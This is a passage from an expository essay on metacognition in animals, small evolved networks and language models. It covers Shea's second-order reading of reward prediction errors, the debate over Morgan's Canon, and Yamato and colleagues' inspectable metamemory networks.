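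If a monkey expects 0.5 units of juice and gets 1, the error is +0.5. A learning rule that corrects a fifth of each error would raise the stored expectation to 0.6. If the monkey had expected 1.5, the same amount of juice would have produced an error of −0.5 and lowered the expectation. Shea argues that these error signals have second-order content. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, the stored expectation represents the reward that an action will bring, and the error signal indicates that this expectation is inaccurate. The error signal is therefore a representation about another representation. Such signals occur in people, other primates and rodents, and perhaps in insects.

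The brain uses the signal to correct the expectation. If content depends on use, this favours Shea's reading over a sceptic's, on which the signal means only that there was more juice than usual.

His view would have an odd effect on the animal debate. The imaginary dolphin that learned a value for each response at each pitch needs an error signal to keep those values up to date, so this standard example of a first-order learner would contain second-order representations.

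That would not make the dolphin's choices metacognitive, though, because it touches the third paddle on the basis of the stored values and uses the error signal only afterwards, to learn from the result. Finding a second-order representation somewhere in a system does not show that the behaviour depends on it. Pretraining similarly corrects a language model by computing an error for each prediction, but the training software does this, and it no longer runs when the finished model answers a question.

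### Who carries the burden of proof

When the evidence fits both a first-order and a second-order account, researchers often use a rule to decide which to prefer. For animals, this is usually Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. It holds that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by higher psychological processes if we can fairly explain it by processes lower on the scale of psychological evolution and development. Some researchers have used the Canon to place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an animal has second-order representations.

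*Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes Morgan's 1903 clarification that his Canon does not rule out explaining behavior by a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

Over 70% of the animal cognition researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments. Many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly, and those who defended it mostly defended a related idea, such as parsimony. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, notes that several philosophers reject the Canon as a way of choosing between explanations, and that one of them, Starzak, would replace it with principles that all sciences share.

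Smith and colleagues object that people apply such rules unevenly. Their model with confidence criteria fitted the choices of Murph, the macaque that sorted boxes of pixels, slightly better than the associative model did, with an average error of 0.014 against 0.019. Yet in their experience, only the associative model's fit persuades other researchers. They argue that researchers should infer nothing about the mechanism from either fit. They point out that seeing someone with an umbrella doesn't prove that it is raining, even if that person always carries one in the rain, because the umbrella might be for the sun.

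They also give an example of a model that deserved to influence the debate, a theory that monkeys learn a category by storing each example they see and comparing new items with all of them. Even a typical item can't be close to every stored example, so the theory implied that the monkey would accept typical items less often than it could. In fact, the monkey accepted them as often as it could. The theory made a prediction that could be shown wrong, and it was, whereas neither model of Murph made such a prediction.

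Bayes' rule shows why a test's ability to discriminate between the two accounts matters more than who has the burden of proof. Suppose someone initially thinks a first-order account is four times as likely as a second-order one. If a successful opt-out test has an 80% chance on both accounts, a success leaves the odds at four to one, however many times researchers repeat the test. But if a result in the four-cell design has a 60% chance on the second-order account and a 5% chance on the first-order one, it is 12 times as likely on the second-order account, and the odds become three to one in that account's favour. A rule like the Canon affects only the starting odds, so it matters most when the experiments fail to discriminate.

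Smith and colleagues deny that associative explanations even start out simpler. They complain that associative theorists have moved from one low-level cue to another as experiments ruled each out, whereas a single ability to monitor uncertainty would explain success in perception, memory and foraging. They add that monkeys and people produce nearly identical curves and have similar brains, so it is simpler to suppose that they use similar processes.

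The argument from shared ancestry has no force for language models, because a model and a person have no common ancestor that could have passed the same mechanism to both. The similarity in what they write can be explained by the model's training on human writing, including what people write when they are unsure. A model's fluent account of its doubts is therefore weaker evidence of a second-order representation than the same account would be from a creature that had never read one.

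However, the same training may make a second-order account less extravagant for a language model than for a monkey. To continue a detective story well, a model has to keep track of which characters don't yet know about a clue, and it probably does so with states that represent what the characters know. If so, the model already has something like the concept of ignorance, and the remaining question is whether it applies that concept to its own states. Morgan's proviso about independent evidence would then count in favour of the second-order account.

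That doesn't show that the model applies it to itself. A model could write good sentences about its own ignorance by treating the assistant as another character and inferring what that character would know.

The first-order accounts in the previous sections appeal to the fame of names, the strength of memories, response competition and self-simulation. Someone might object that the explanation changes from task to task, and prefer a single ability to monitor oneself. But language models need most of these processes for their ordinary work, so they weren't invented to explain away the results. If there is a single ability, then among models that are equally good at the underlying questions, the ones that delegate most sensibly should also be the best at avoiding an answer they cannot see and at noticing injected concepts. If success in one task were only weakly related to success in the others,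 a single ability would explain less than it first appears to.

### A network small enough to inspect

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, which is a great advantage over studying monkeys. Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022), in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, show what this access could make possible, using networks with at most 16 neurons besides the inputs. They bred the networks over 1,000 generations, keeping and varying those that did best on a version of Hampton's memory task.

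Each trial showed the network a pattern of five digits, one of them a 1 and the rest 0s, followed by a delay of variable length. As in Hampton's design, the network could decline the test on two thirds of the trials. Declining earned a reward of 0.3, and a correct answer earned 1. Random noise disturbed the network throughout, so it gradually forgot the pattern.

The network they analysed behaved much like Hampton's monkey. After a delay of 40 steps, it was right on 34% to 36% of the compulsory tests, depending on the pattern, and on 76% to 84% of those it chose to take. It declined about three quarters of the tests. The researchers checked how it would have done on those, and it scored around 20%, the chance level with five patterns.

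They could also trace how it did this:

1. When a pattern arrives, the network stores it in the strengths of five connections, which lead from the inputs to one central neuron. The sign of each connection reflects whether the digit was 1 or 0.
2. During the delay, two other neurons hold these connections steady by cancelling each other out. Noise sometimes upsets the balance, and the connections then tend to drift towards their lowest value.
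3. When it is time to choose, every input receives the same constant, 0.25. The central neuron adds up what comes through the five connections, along with a signal that marks the choice phase.
4. If the sum is negative, the central neuron alters other connections so that the neuron for declining becomes active.

In an example with invented numbers, a fresh memory might have connections of −3, −3, −3, −3 and 10. They add up to −2, and multiplying by 0.25 gives −0.5. If the choice signal contributes 4, the total is 3.5 and the network takes the test. After a long delay, the connections might be −9, −9, −9, −9 and 2. They add up to −34, and multiplying by 0.25 gives −8.5. With the same choice signal, the total is −4.5 and the network declines.

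Inspecting the network settles several questions that years of behavioural work on monkeys left open. The network's choice to decline depends on the condition of its stored memory. It doesn't depend on the particular pattern, and the other responses don't have to be weak. Networks in the group's earlier work passed similar tests in less impressive ways. Some declined patterns that were hard to remember, whatever the state of their memory. Others responded to a general disturbance in the network, much like the rule that responds to a high norm.

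Yamato and colleagues go further and claim that the network has a second-order representation. The central neuron checks the memory, and the result is stored in the connections it alters. They take those altered connections to represent whether the network remembers. One of their ten runs produced a network that met this standard. They also sketch a similar network in which the neuron for declining competes directly with the neurons for answering. It would also decline when its memory had faded, but they class it as first-order because the result of checking the memory acts directly on the choice and the network never represents that result.

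The two networks can't be told apart by their choices, so the only evidence is their wiring. They differ in whether the result passes through an extra stored step before the choice. That difference alone doesn't show that the state is about the network's memory, since a thermostat with a memory chip between its temperature-sensitive strip and its switch would also have an extra stored step. Deciding whether the state is about the network's memory also requires a theory of representation.

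The three kinds of evidence suggest two further experiments. Researchers could damage the memory in ways that never occurred during evolution and see whether the network still declined the test. They could also lower the choice signal in a network with an intact memory, so that the sum became negative and the network declined a test it would have passed. If other processes relied on the same assessment of the memory, it would be literally true that the network was wrong about its own memory. There is some sign that they do, since Yamato and colleagues found that the central neuron's monitoring of the memory also guides which pattern the network picks during the test.
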